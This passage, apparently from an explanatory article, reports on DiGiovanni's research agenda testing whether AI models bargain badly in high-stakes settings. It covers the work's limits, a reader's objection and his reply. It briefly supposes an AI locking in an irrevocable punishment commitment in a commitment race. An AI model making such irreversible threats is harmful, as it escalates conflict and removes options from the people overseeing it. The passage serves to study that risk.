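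DiGiovanni acknowledges that clear failures may turn up in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and that it is uncertain how well findings about today's models will apply to later ones. Interventions could also have harmful side effects, which is why the tests focus on narrow mistakes rather than on how hard a model bargains. In April 2026 he reported an informal impression that models were mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with plenty of background material. Models improve quickly, so this could soon be out of date. The work is also small in scale. The Center said a lack of staff was holding it back, and it planned a four-week online course in August, partly to find people to hire.

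When the agenda appeared, one reader asked why powerful AIs wouldn't figure this out for themselves, and what tests on current models could reveal about them. The reader thought the few people working on conceptual AI safety should choose a problem more likely to matter. DiGiovanni answered that researchers often study current AIs to prepare for dangerous ones, and he saw no reason this would work less well here than for other problems. On the first question, he repeated that AIs probably will figure it out, but that they or their developers may have closed off the option by then. He didn't expect this to persuade anyone who wasn't already worried about conflict between AIs.

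The critic's point is an argument against trying to settle the theory of fair bargaining now, since later systems could presumably do that better, but it is a much weaker argument against keeping options open. Even an AI that understands commitment races perfectly can't undo a punishment rule that an earlier version of it made irrevocable, and its understanding may not help if it hands its decisions to people who have never heard of the problem.
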